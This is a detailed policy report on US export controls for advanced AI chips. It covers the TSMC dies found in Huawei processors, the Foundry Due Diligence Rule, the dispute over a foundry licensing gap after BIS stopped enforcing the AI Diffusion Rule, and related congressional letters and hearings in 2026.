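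Lutnick agreed to testify only after a scandal in November, months after the June statement. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US officials believed she had been an asset of Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, China denied the espionage and smuggling allegations, and Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang later that month. Critics inside and outside the administration accused Lutnick of delaying action against Megaspeed. He agreed to testify on December 10, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick Agrees to Testify as Bessent Blames Him* (2026).

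On December 1, Lutnick backed out. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling", according to Inquisitr, and said he was "prepared to compel" Lutnick, a remark also quoted in ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, promised to vote for a subpoena. He told reporters that Commerce appeared to be failing to enforce export controls, but stressed that he was not making an accusation, according to Inquisitr. His remarks were close to what Warren and Kim had alleged in June.

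Scott also summoned Kessler and ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro, along with all export control letters issued since January 1, 2025. Preserving the records does not make them public, but if they include BIS's advisory opinions, they could help settle whether the agency ever told a company in writing that it could sell to Chinese subsidiaries without a license.

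Lutnick soon agreed to the new date of December 17. On December 3, the committee still voted to authorize Scott to subpoena him if he failed to appear, in a voice vote with no audible opposition (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had pushed for the vote, which took place during a hearing where Huang was the only witness. Huang had turned down Warren's invitation in June.

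The December hearing may not explain why BIS left the rules on subsidiaries unclear for a year, as Warren and Kim asked. Lotz and Pantazi expected questions about Megaspeed and delayed action on smuggling. The subjects do overlap. *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an agency report that ChinaTechNews published without human editing, describes a congressional inquiry into whether Commerce delayed closing loopholes for chips outside mainland China. On December 3, Kim raised another subject, telling the committee that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba.

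Warren may soon be able to call Lutnick back herself if his answers are unsatisfactory. Democrats won the Senate in November and take control in January, and Warren, as the committee's senior Democrat, would be in line to chair it.

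## How Huawei got chips from TSMC, and the rule written in response

When the senators worried about foundries, they had TSMC in mind. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made millions of AI chip parts that very probably ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company it had officially stopped supplying in 2020. In January 2025, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which a foundry must treat an advanced chip as a controlled AI chip unless set checks show otherwise. BIS had split the regulation of these chips between two rules, which led to the 2026 dispute over whether failing those checks still meant that a foundry needed a license.

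### The TSMC die in Huawei's processor

An AI processor starts as a die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The foundry or a separate packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a finished chip, often beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips.

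Huawei could not lawfully have ordered the die itself because it is on the Entity List, and US controls apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American equipment. But the die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a chip design company based in China, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story that Claims Journal republished as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, informed the US and Taiwanese governments.

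Commerce acted fairly quickly, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping chips to China if they were suitable for AI and made with a 7-nanometer or more advanced process. In January 2025 it added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, in a measure BIS linked to the new foundry rule. BIS listed two of the 16 under Singapore and the rest under China.

In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. Huawei seems to have built at least some 910Cs from dies it obtained before TSMC cut off Sophgo.

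Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not reach it the following April. The denial could be technically true if another company bought the dies from Sophgo and passed them on, but it doesn't explain how a die matching Sophgo's order got into Huawei's processor. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" in a letter to Kessler on August 6, 2026, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026).

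When the first report of a Commerce Department investigation appeared in October 2024, TSMC said it was a law-abiding company with a "robust and comprehensive export system", according to the Taipei Times (2024). In its annual report for 2024, TSMC acknowledged that one type of chip it made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". It also wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

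That is a reasonable defense against the charge that TSMC should have spotted Huawei, but a weaker one against the charge that it should have refused Sophgo. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and TSMC already needed a US license to make controlled AI chips for any customer in China. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for a company headquartered in China.

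So TSMC could have stopped the sale without knowing Huawei was involved, if it had recognized what it was making. It is unclear what Sophgo told TSMC about the die. Moolenaar wrote that before 2025 Chinese companies and their fronts "could simply lie" to foundries about a chip's specifications and its final user. BIS's explanation of its new rule also focuses on false specifications.

### How many dies

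Published estimates of the number of dies range from more than 2 million to nearly 3 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Heim estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design and thought they had likely gone to Huawei. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, yielding around 2.9 million dies, according to a news report posted on the forum SemiWiki.

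These figures don't conflict, because the officials gave CSIS a minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reported it as a maximum, "as many as two million". If the analysts are right, the total was closer to three million. But the analysts' numbers are so similar that they may come from the same source, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

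The newer Ascend 910C also combines two dies, so 2.9 million dies would make at most 1.45 million of these chips, and fewer once Huawei had discarded the defective ones. Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn the dies into working processors. CSIS thought it had stockpiled enough for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025), while Patel expected China to run short.

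Even so, the leak was large, several times the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that one unnamed source attributed to the subsidiary gap in June 2026. The evidence for it is also much better, because TechInsights examined some of the hardware.

### The investigation of TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Export control regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which would be $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million. A $1 billion penalty would be more than three times the $300 million that BIS imposed on Seagate in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei.

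Commerce had taken no public action against TSMC at that point. Its first step is normally a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. Senior officials sounded willing to send one. Lutnick had promised "a dramatic increase in enforcement and fines" in March 2025, and Kessler had told senators at his nomination hearing that the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern".

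Sixteen months later, in his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential". The delay may have an innocent explanation, since the case involves a large volume of orders and TSMC says it is cooperating. The administration also had reasons not to hurry, as TSMC had announced $100 billion of new US investment in March 2025 and Washington was negotiating with Taiwan over trade. No public evidence shows which of these factors contributed to the delay.

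### Why the old checks failed

BIS had already tried to help foundries spot disguised AI chips in 2023, when it told them to be suspicious of any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate, and if it still had doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS or apply for a license.

In the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained why this had not been enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to fall under the controls, but the warning sign did not help foundries identify them. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have a packaging company build it into something above the limit.

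The foundry might also be unable to work out a chip's performance itself. BIS understood that some contracts barred foundries from analyzing customers' confidential design files, and that performance was hard to judge from those files.

This difficulty comes from how 3A090 defines an AI chip. The main measure is total processing performance, which is 2 × the trillions of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second × the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that can do 150 trillion such operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, just enough to fall under 3A090.a. A chip scoring 1,600 or more also qualifies if its "performance density", a measure of performance relative to chip area, is at least 5.92. The foundry has largely had to trust the designer to report these numbers accurately.

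BIS therefore looked for things a foundry could check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and can estimate how many transistors fit on a die. BIS's stated reason for the new rule was that companies had asked for clearer guidance on due diligence. Warren and Moolenaar both describe it as a response to the Huawei case, which fits the timing. BIS itself wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical".

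### The presumption

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply with its new requirements from January 31. It applies to foundries and to the packaging and testing companies that turn dies into finished chips. It covers every logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. This includes phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips.

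A foundry that wants to ship such a chip must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. The second part of the presumption matters because 3A090 excludes chips meant for other uses if they score below 4,800. A customer's claim that the chip is something else isn't enough to overcome the presumption, but the foundry can do so in three ways.

The first is to rely on an approved or authorized designer. If the designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance falls outside 3A090.a, the foundry can accept it. BIS began with 33 approved designers that US agencies had vetted, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Boeing. Others can apply, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

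The rule treated authorized designers more leniently. Until April 13, 2026, any designer could qualify if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of the mostly allied countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, neither it nor its ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, and it agreed to let the foundry report on it to BIS. After that date, the January 2025 text also required the designer to have applied for approved status, and its authorization would lapse 180 days after it applied unless it was approved. A designer that applied on April 13 would have had until about October 10 to win approval.

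The foundry can also do the packaging itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and state that the finished chip has few enough transistors. Or one of the 24 packaging companies on a second BIS list, such as Amkor and ASE, can do the packaging and make the same statement. TSMC and Samsung are on that list too. The limits rise over time for chips without HBM, presumably because ordinary processors keep gaining transistors:

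| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (BIS set no higher limit) |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

BIS allowed 35 billion transistors for shipments completed "in 2027" and 40 billion from 2029, but set no figure for 2028. The omission looks like an oversight.

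To estimate the transistor count, a foundry multiplies each advanced die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adds the results for all the advanced dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two in one package count as 50 billion and fail. Who does the packaging matters because a foundry that ships bare dies can't know how many will end up in one package. The method tends to overestimate, so in close cases the foundry may use standard design tools to get a better count from the chip's layout file.

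If this rule had been in force in 2023, Sophgo would have found it much harder to get the chips. As a Chinese company, it could not have been an approved or authorized designer, so TSMC could not have relied on its statement of the transistor count. TSMC would have needed proof from its own packaging operation or an approved packaging company, which a buyer who wanted bare dies for Huawei to assemble could not have supplied. Without that proof, TSMC would have had to apply for a license to ship to China, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it.

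A better-disguised front company might still have evaded the rule, at least at first. Before April 2026, a firm that set up a headquarters in Taiwan or Japan and hid its Chinese owner could claim to be an authorized designer without the US government vetting it first. The safeguard was the foundry's own check, backed by reports to BIS.

### What foundries must report

Foundries must report every quarter on the 3A090.a chips they make for authorized designers, including chips they only presume to be in that class. Each report includes the designer's name, a contact there, the products and the quantities sold. The first was due on May 31, 2025, eighteen days after BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

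Each report also includes a vetting form on the designer. Among other things, the foundry must check:

- whether the company has a website and a valid address, and whether public records match its claims about its size
- whether its parent, subsidiaries or ultimate owner have their headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country
- whether it is overpaying, or paying through companies in countries that have nothing else to do with the order
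- whether it has refused to say who will use the chips.

A "yes" to any of the form's warning signs means the foundry has to investigate before going ahead with the sale. The questions are sensible, though a well-funded front company could prepare for most of them. Sales volume might be harder to disguise. A little-known designer ordering half a million AI dies in a quarter would stand out in BIS's records, even if the foundry had seen nothing wrong.

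Foundries don't have to report on designers that BIS has already approved, or on chips whose transistor count shows they fall outside 3A090.a. BIS predicted only 375 additional license applications a year, since most of the foundries' revenue came from designers in the favored countries.

### Where the license requirement comes from

This part of the rule determines only what kind of chip a foundry has. If the foundry can't overcome the presumption, it must "comply with all license requirements applicable to items specified in 3A090.a". For those requirements, the license table in the 3A090 entry refers to § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the worldwide license requirement.

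That paragraph came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the foundry rule. BIS designed the two rules as a pair and wrote that the paragraph "works in conjunction with" the new presumption. *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a client note from that month by the law firm Covington, also attributes the worldwide license requirement to the two rules together.

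The AI Diffusion Rule also supplied some of the exceptions, those for production work and for shipments to companies in certain allied countries. The presumption is correct for Nvidia's Blackwell dies, so no datasheet can show that they fall outside 3A090.a. Without exceptions, the worldwide requirement would have meant a license every time TSMC sent these dies to another company for packaging. In the foundry rule, BIS limited the use of these exceptions for such chips to designs from approved or authorized designers.

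The text of the foundry rule does not seem to impose a license requirement, whatever BIS intended. BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that it "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies, but the rule's only change to § 742.6 concerned chipmaking equipment. Warren wrote in a July 17, 2026 letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that the foundry rule "does not itself require export licenses".

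BIS issued the foundry checks and the AI Diffusion Rule as separate rules in January 2025, although the House Select Committee on China wrote in its background note to *Moolenaar* (2026) that BIS folded the checks into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024. BIS's announcement in May 2025 named only the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry checks remained in effect, but the license requirement behind them was in a rule that BIS had told its staff not to enforce.

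The timing of the compliance dates, however, supports the view that the requirement survived for foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given most companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. But in a correction to the foundry rule that February, BIS stated that the worldwide requirement applied from January 31 to any chip subject to the presumption. Foundries had therefore had to comply with the requirement for more than three months when BIS made its announcement, so BIS could have treated it differently from the parts of the rule that did not yet require compliance.

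The same correction fixed a drafting error in the January license table, which had applied the requirement to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", which covers the chips BIS most wanted to control. But the corrected text still has a passage requiring foundries to presume that chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors are AI chips, while BIS's own explanation has the limit the other way round.

A chip designer in Malaysia that claims Malaysian owners and is not on BIS's approved list might order bare dies from TSMC. Malaysia is outside the favored country groups, so the company can't be an authorized designer, and TSMC has to presume that the dies belong in 3A090.a. With the worldwide requirement in force, TSMC must get a license, which gives BIS a chance to look into who really owns the company. If BIS enforces the requirement only for Chinese-headquartered buyers, TSMC could classify the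 dies correctly and still conclude that it needs no license, because Malaysia is not a restricted destination and the buyer appears to be Malaysian.

If the real customer is Chinese, the sale still violates the headquarters-based requirement, but TSMC may not find out until someone takes a finished processor apart. This possible opening, the foundry gap, is narrower than the one Huawei used because a buyer as openly Chinese as Sophgo would still need a license. It favors companies that hide their ownership well.

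## The Banks and Kim letter of June 8 and the administration's answer

On June 8, 2026, a week after calling for Lutnick to testify, Andy Kim and Republican Jim Banks sent Kessler a letter asking BIS to directly address custom chip orders by Chinese companies' subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*. BIS's May 31 guidance did not mention such orders, which customers place with foundries for chips of their own design. FDD (2026) had criticized the same omission on June 2.

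### What the senators wanted

The letter's request was narrower than the June 1 statement. Banks and Kim wrote to the official who could fix the problem and asked him to make a decision about foundries rather than explain past mistakes. That probably made the letter easier for a Republican to sign.

Banks and Kim wrote that the gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing if BIS left it open. They added that export controls offered "no meaningful protection" if companies could get around them by placing orders at the world's most advanced foundry.

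There is some logic to this. The United States restricts both the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy and the machines they need to make their own. A Chinese company that can order from TSMC has much less need of either, because it can design a chip itself and have TSMC make it better than Chinese factories could. But "every other restriction" goes too far, because the company would still need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States also controls.

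It is less clear which customers the senators had in mind. Reuters says their letter was about overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it says McGuire's warning, which it links to the letter, was about front companies. The difference matters because BIS had just said that subsidiaries needed a license. If Banks and Kim were worried only about subsidiaries that admit to having a Chinese parent, they already had most of what they were asking for. They more likely meant hidden subsidiaries too, since a front company that a Chinese firm secretly owns is also its subsidiary.

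### One order from two buyers

Suppose a chip design company in Malaysia orders 100,000 AI dies from TSMC. Each die has 40 billion transistors, and the company plans to have the dies packaged with high-bandwidth memory. It tells TSMC that its owners are Malaysian.

TSMC has to presume that these dies are controlled AI chips. Only a low transistor count could overcome that presumption, because the company is neither an approved nor an authorized designer. A single die already exceeds the limit of 30 billion transistors.

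Now suppose a second Malaysian company places the same order but tells TSMC that its parent is in Shenzhen. Whether TSMC needs a license for each order depends on the date:

| Period | No declared Chinese parent | Declared Chinese subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement (January 31 to May 13, 2025) | License needed | License needed |
| Non-enforcement (May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026) | Disputed | Disputed |
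| After the guidance of May 31, 2026 | Still disputed | License needed |

Full enforcement lasted only 102 days for foundries. During that time, TSMC would have needed a license for either order because the AI Diffusion Rule required one for every destination. The rule had an exception for small shipments, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the limit at roughly 1,700 chips with the power of Nvidia's H100, an older data center chip. The order for 100,000 finished chips would exceed that limit even if each chip were only a tenth as powerful as an H100, because together they would equal 10,000 H100s.

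TSMC would therefore have had to apply to BIS before shipping, and BIS could have asked who owned the first company and who would use its chips. A real Malaysian business might well have received a license, but a front company would have had to defend its story to officials whose job is to check it. The application would also have been the only routine way for BIS to learn of the order, because foundries' quarterly reports cover authorized designers and this company is not one.

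Then BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. TSMC would have had to decide for itself whether the announcement covered the license requirement for foundries. With the declared subsidiary, TSMC would have faced the same doubt as a server company selling Blackwell chips.

The May 31 guidance removed the doubt about the declared subsidiary. BIS did not limit the guidance to finished chips from companies like Nvidia, and a die made to order in Taiwan can fall under 3A090.a just as Nvidia's Blackwell does. The subsidiary could tell TSMC that its die was something less sensitive, such as a networking chip, but the presumption prevents TSMC from relying on that claim alone. So the guidance already addressed this part of the senators' concern, at least if foundries were still applying the presumption.

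The guidance did nothing about the company that claims Malaysian owners. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, BIS was still not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule for .a chips going somewhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, if the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. On paper, this company meets those conditions, even if its real owner is in Shenzhen.

A front company could also still set up in Taiwan or Japan and try to pass as an authorized designer. BIS had planned to make such designers apply for its approval after April 13, 2026, but BIS (2026) postponed the date until at least the end of the year in a final rule that month. Clearer guidance on the license requirement would not have closed this second loophole, because it did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

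### The case that foundries no longer had to check

McGuire, who by June was at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, had made the argument about foundries since the day the guidance came out. ChinaTalk billed the foundry gap as "still wide open" when McGuire appeared on its podcast in June.

His reading depends on the fact that the foundry rule, which CSIS calls a supplement to the AI Diffusion Rule, borrowed its license requirement from that rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the foundry rule was left without an enforced license requirement. TSMC could fail to overcome the presumption for the Malaysian company's dies and still ship them, so there was little reason to carry out the check.

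Warren made the same argument in her July 17 letter to Kessler, citing McGuire's posts. She wrote that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it effective, and that TSMC and other foundries might again make chips for "unvetted intermediaries in third countries" (Senate Banking Committee).

BIS's reasoning on May 31 gives McGuire some support. The agency had argued that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers survived because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, but the requirement for a Malaysian-owned company ordering chips from TSMC was no older than that rule. In his August letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar acknowledged that the worldwide license requirement behind the foundry rule "first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule". The foundry requirement therefore looks like one of the new requirements the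 agency had abandoned, under the test it applied to subsidiaries.

The guidance may even have made matters slightly worse. Before May 31, a cautious lawyer at a foundry could say that BIS had never explained how far its non-enforcement went. In the guidance, BIS said that it was still not enforcing the worldwide requirement for buyers without Chinese parents, and made no exception for foundries.

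McGuire's reading is less persuasive if it means that all of the foundries' duties had lapsed. The quarterly reports and vetting forms for authorized designers come from the foundry rule, which BIS had not suspended. TSMC still had to ask a Japanese designer about its ownership and payments. Oddly, TSMC could have had fewer duties toward an unknown company in Malaysia, because the rule was supposed to handle such companies through license applications.

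### The case that the requirement survived

According to Moolenaar, many in the semiconductor industry appeared to follow the stricter reading. On this view, BIS dropped the worldwide requirement for ordinary exporters but kept it for foundries and packaging companies.

The best argument for this is that BIS did not change the foundry rule. It is hard to see why an agency would make foundries presume that a chip is controlled if it did not care what they did next. The early compliance date for foundries also supports this view.

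BIS also continued to maintain the rule. When it postponed the April 2026 date, eleven months after the announcement, it described the presumption for foundries' exports and cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph with the worldwide license requirement. The citation suggests that the requirement still applied to foundries, but it appears in a passage recounting what the January 2025 rule had done, so it may be only an accurate summary of the old text.

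Law firms generally treated the foundry rule as still in force. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) states that, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, it "remains in effect". That is right, but McGuire could agree, because a foundry can be bound by the presumption and still be unsure whether BIS will enforce the license requirement that follows. Even in November, Morrison Foerster wrote of a "lack of clarity" since May 2025 about which elements of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied.

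Under formal law, the stricter reading is clearly the better one because the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect, as Pillsbury concluded from GAO's decision. But the same argument applies to every Blackwell sale abroad, and BIS plainly did not expect sellers to get licenses for all of them.

On the practical question of what BIS would enforce, McGuire seems to have had the better argument after May 31. The stricter reading fits BIS's likely intentions, but it requires a foundry to assume an exception that BIS had two good opportunities to state and did not. Moolenaar wanted the requirement enforced but thought the wording was a problem. He warned that foundries might adopt the looser reading, or use it "as cover against any future enforcement actions".

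TSMC had its own reasons to be strict. It was already under investigation over the Huawei dies, and if Hogan Lovells are right that BIS can now hold a seller liable without showing it knew of the Chinese parent, TSMC would be liable even if a front company had fooled it. Applying for an unnecessary license would have cost much less than a penalty. These incentives are stronger than those facing a small server distributor, and few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the foundry gap probably tempted fewer sellers than the subsidiary gap did. But a front company needs only one foundry to make a mistake, and a single order can be very large.

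BIS could also have sent foundries "is-informed" letters, the kind of company-specific order that already bound Nvidia. According to ChinaTalk, one such letter in June restricted foreign access to a new AI model, which went offline within a day. A similar letter covering unknown designers in other countries would have closed most of the gap without public guidance. There is no evidence that BIS sent one.

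### Whether anyone used the gap

Nobody has publicly identified a chip that reached a Chinese company through the foundry gap. Politico reported on June 23, as quoted in Warren's letter, that the loophole might be letting an "unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing.

The most direct evidence against this is Moolenaar's statement that, "to our knowledge", TSMC and the other foundries had adhered to the rule since it took effect. He also wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other customers over concerns like those about Sophgo. Moolenaar had good reason to look for violations, and he described in the same letter how badly TSMC had been fooled in the past, which makes his statement somewhat more credible. But it is hedged, and presumably rests in part on what the companies told his committee. He also asked BIS in the letter whether it had found any diversion, so he evidently did not consider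 the matter settled.

A new front company would also have had trouble getting a large order accepted in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters after the company's annual meeting that customers wanted more AI chips than TSMC could supply, according to the Taipei Times. A foundry with that much demand has little reason to give capacity to an unknown firm in Malaysia. But a Chinese company could try ordering through an established designer instead.

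The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. A new chip can take many months to go from design to production, so an order first planned after May 2025 might have produced little by the summer of 2026. Huawei's dies also came to light only well after TSMC had begun making them. If foundries had stopped applying for licenses, BIS would have lost the paperwork most likely to alert it.

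The foundry gap was a real uncertainty in the rules, but few foundries, and perhaps none, acted on it. It was a good candidate for a quick clarification because, if the industry was already following the stricter reading, BIS could have confirmed that reading with almost no burden on honest companies.

### The June 17 FAQ

BIS issued more guidance nine days after the letter, but did not mention foundries. The "Frequently Asked Questions" document contains one question, which is whether the May 31 guidance covers only the chips and computers in 3A090.a and 4A090.a, or also related products that contain those chips but appear elsewhere on the control list. BIS answered that the guidance covers them all.

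This helped server companies, because some of their products also use encryption and therefore fall under those other entries. It did not help TSMC decide how to handle a designer with no declared Chinese parent.

The file's original name suggested that BIS had once intended to say more. According to Warren's letter, the agency first posted the document as "fdd-faqs-06-17-26", then renamed it "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. "FDD" is the usual abbreviation for the Foundry Due Diligence Rule and does not refer here to the think tank with the same initials. McGuire posted about the document on June 19, and the Internet Archive saved a copy under its original name the next day.

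On June 23 Politico published a story headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". Together with the file name, the headline makes it likely that BIS drafted an answer about foundries and that someone decided not to publish it. The file name alone would be weak evidence, because an employee might have been preparing a separate document on foundries and saved this one under its name by mistake. The two pieces of evidence may not be fully independent, since McGuire had drawn attention to the document four days before the story appeared.

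It is not clear who dropped the guidance or why. Officials may have thought it unnecessary because the big foundries were still applying for licenses. They may have been embarrassed to confirm that BIS was enforcing a worldwide license requirement from a Biden rule that the Trump administration had condemned and promised to replace. They may also have wanted to avoid another dispute with Beijing, which had protested about the May 31 guidance. Only the first explanation is a reason to think the silence was harmless, and BIS could have made that argument openly.

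### Criticism of Kessler and the White House's defense

By this time, complaints about BIS had spread well beyond foundries. On June 17, the day of the FAQ, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported that sources described dysfunction, low productivity and low morale at the agency. Warren cited the article in her July 27 letter on BIS staffing, along with a July 8 Politico story about Kessler whose headline included the phrase "a massive screw-up" (Senate Banking Committee).

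The Politico story said BIS's failures might let Beijing obtain thousands of advanced American chips, according to the Taiwanese outlet TechNews' *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026). Several former officials accused the government of delaying decisions and said the agency had stalled.

The White House called Kessler an important asset and argued that former officials' anonymous attacks only proved that he was capable of making decisions. This is a rather weak reply to people who said that decisions were not being made. Anonymous critics can have grudges, and some of these may have lost arguments with Kessler while they were in government. But no one had to trust an anonymous source to see that BIS had left a question about foundries unanswered for more than a year.

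### Kessler's testimony on July 14

Kessler had a chance to answer the foundry question publicly when he defended BIS's budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but he did not raise it himself. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), concentrated on enforcement. He said that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and that its administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the 2025 total.

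He listed the main cases of the past year:

- Applied Materials agreed to a $252 million settlement over illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment.
- Cadence Design Systems received a $95 million penalty over illegal exports of chip design software.
- Bosch settled for $36 million in a case about electronics and automotive software that reached a company on the Entity List.
- Prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

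This record makes it hard to defend the broad charge that BIS had given up on enforcement. But none of the cases involved a foundry making chips for a disguised customer, and TSMC does not appear in the statement.

Kessler complained mainly about a lack of staff. He said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The actual request was more modest and would raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669, with 65 officials stationed abroad instead of 25.

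More agents would help BIS investigate front companies, but a shortage of investigators strengthens the case for requiring license applications for suspicious orders. An application lets BIS review an order before the chips are made. Otherwise, agents have to find the front company themselves, possibly after its owner has built a data center.

Members of both parties were unhappy, according to the legislative news service Legis1 (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed Kessler on why the May 31 guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized Commerce for adding no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October. Much of the attention went to Kessler's confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200 chips to China with the government's approval. He described the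 number as very small, although BIS had approved licenses for about $10 billion worth.

Young Kim, a California Republican who chairs the subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific, raised the question about foundries. She said that Chinese companies unable to buy American AI chips "go straight to the source" and hire TSMC to make chips for them, hiding behind shell or front companies. She cited the Huawei case and asked whether BIS was properly enforcing the rules it had written in response, according to Wang and LaMattina's *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*.

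This was closer to McGuire's concern than the wording Reuters used for the Banks and Kim letter, because it was plainly about companies that conceal their owners. Rep. Young Kim's office was less precise afterwards, describing the problem as Chinese companies getting "U.S.-designed AI chips through overseas foundry subsidiaries". The chips Huawei obtained from TSMC were for Huawei's own processors, and TSMC was not a subsidiary.

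Kessler replied that if a foundry provided advanced AI chips to a front company for a firm in a D:5 country, "that would absolutely be a violation". This was the closest any administration statement that summer came to answering Banks and Kim. Kessler clearly warned foundries, and by setting no condition about what a foundry knew, he may have implied that it would be in violation even if it had been deceived.

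But both sides in the legal argument already agreed that such a sale was illegal. They disagreed about whether TSMC had to apply for a license before anyone knew who was behind the order. Kessler's answer was compatible with either view. TSMC had made the dies for Sophgo even though that order was also illegal.

Kessler could have resolved this by adding that foundries still needed a license whenever they could not overcome the presumption. Three days later, Warren wrote to him that he had "failed to confirm" that BIS was enforcing the requirement.

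## Warren's demand for records and the House chairman's request

Lutnick could decline when Warren called for him to testify in June. Her July 17 letter to Kessler was harder to refuse, at least legally, because she cited a law requiring the Commerce Department to give Congress its export control records. Warren released the letter on July 23 and gave Kessler until August 7 to comply, according to the Senate Banking Committee. Two weeks later, Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote to Kessler about the same foundry problem in a much friendlier tone.

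### The right to see the records

Warren relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h)(2)(B)(i). Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, if the chairman or ranking minority member of the responsible committee asks, Commerce must make available to the committee "any information obtained at any time" under the export regulations, including license applications and companies' reports.

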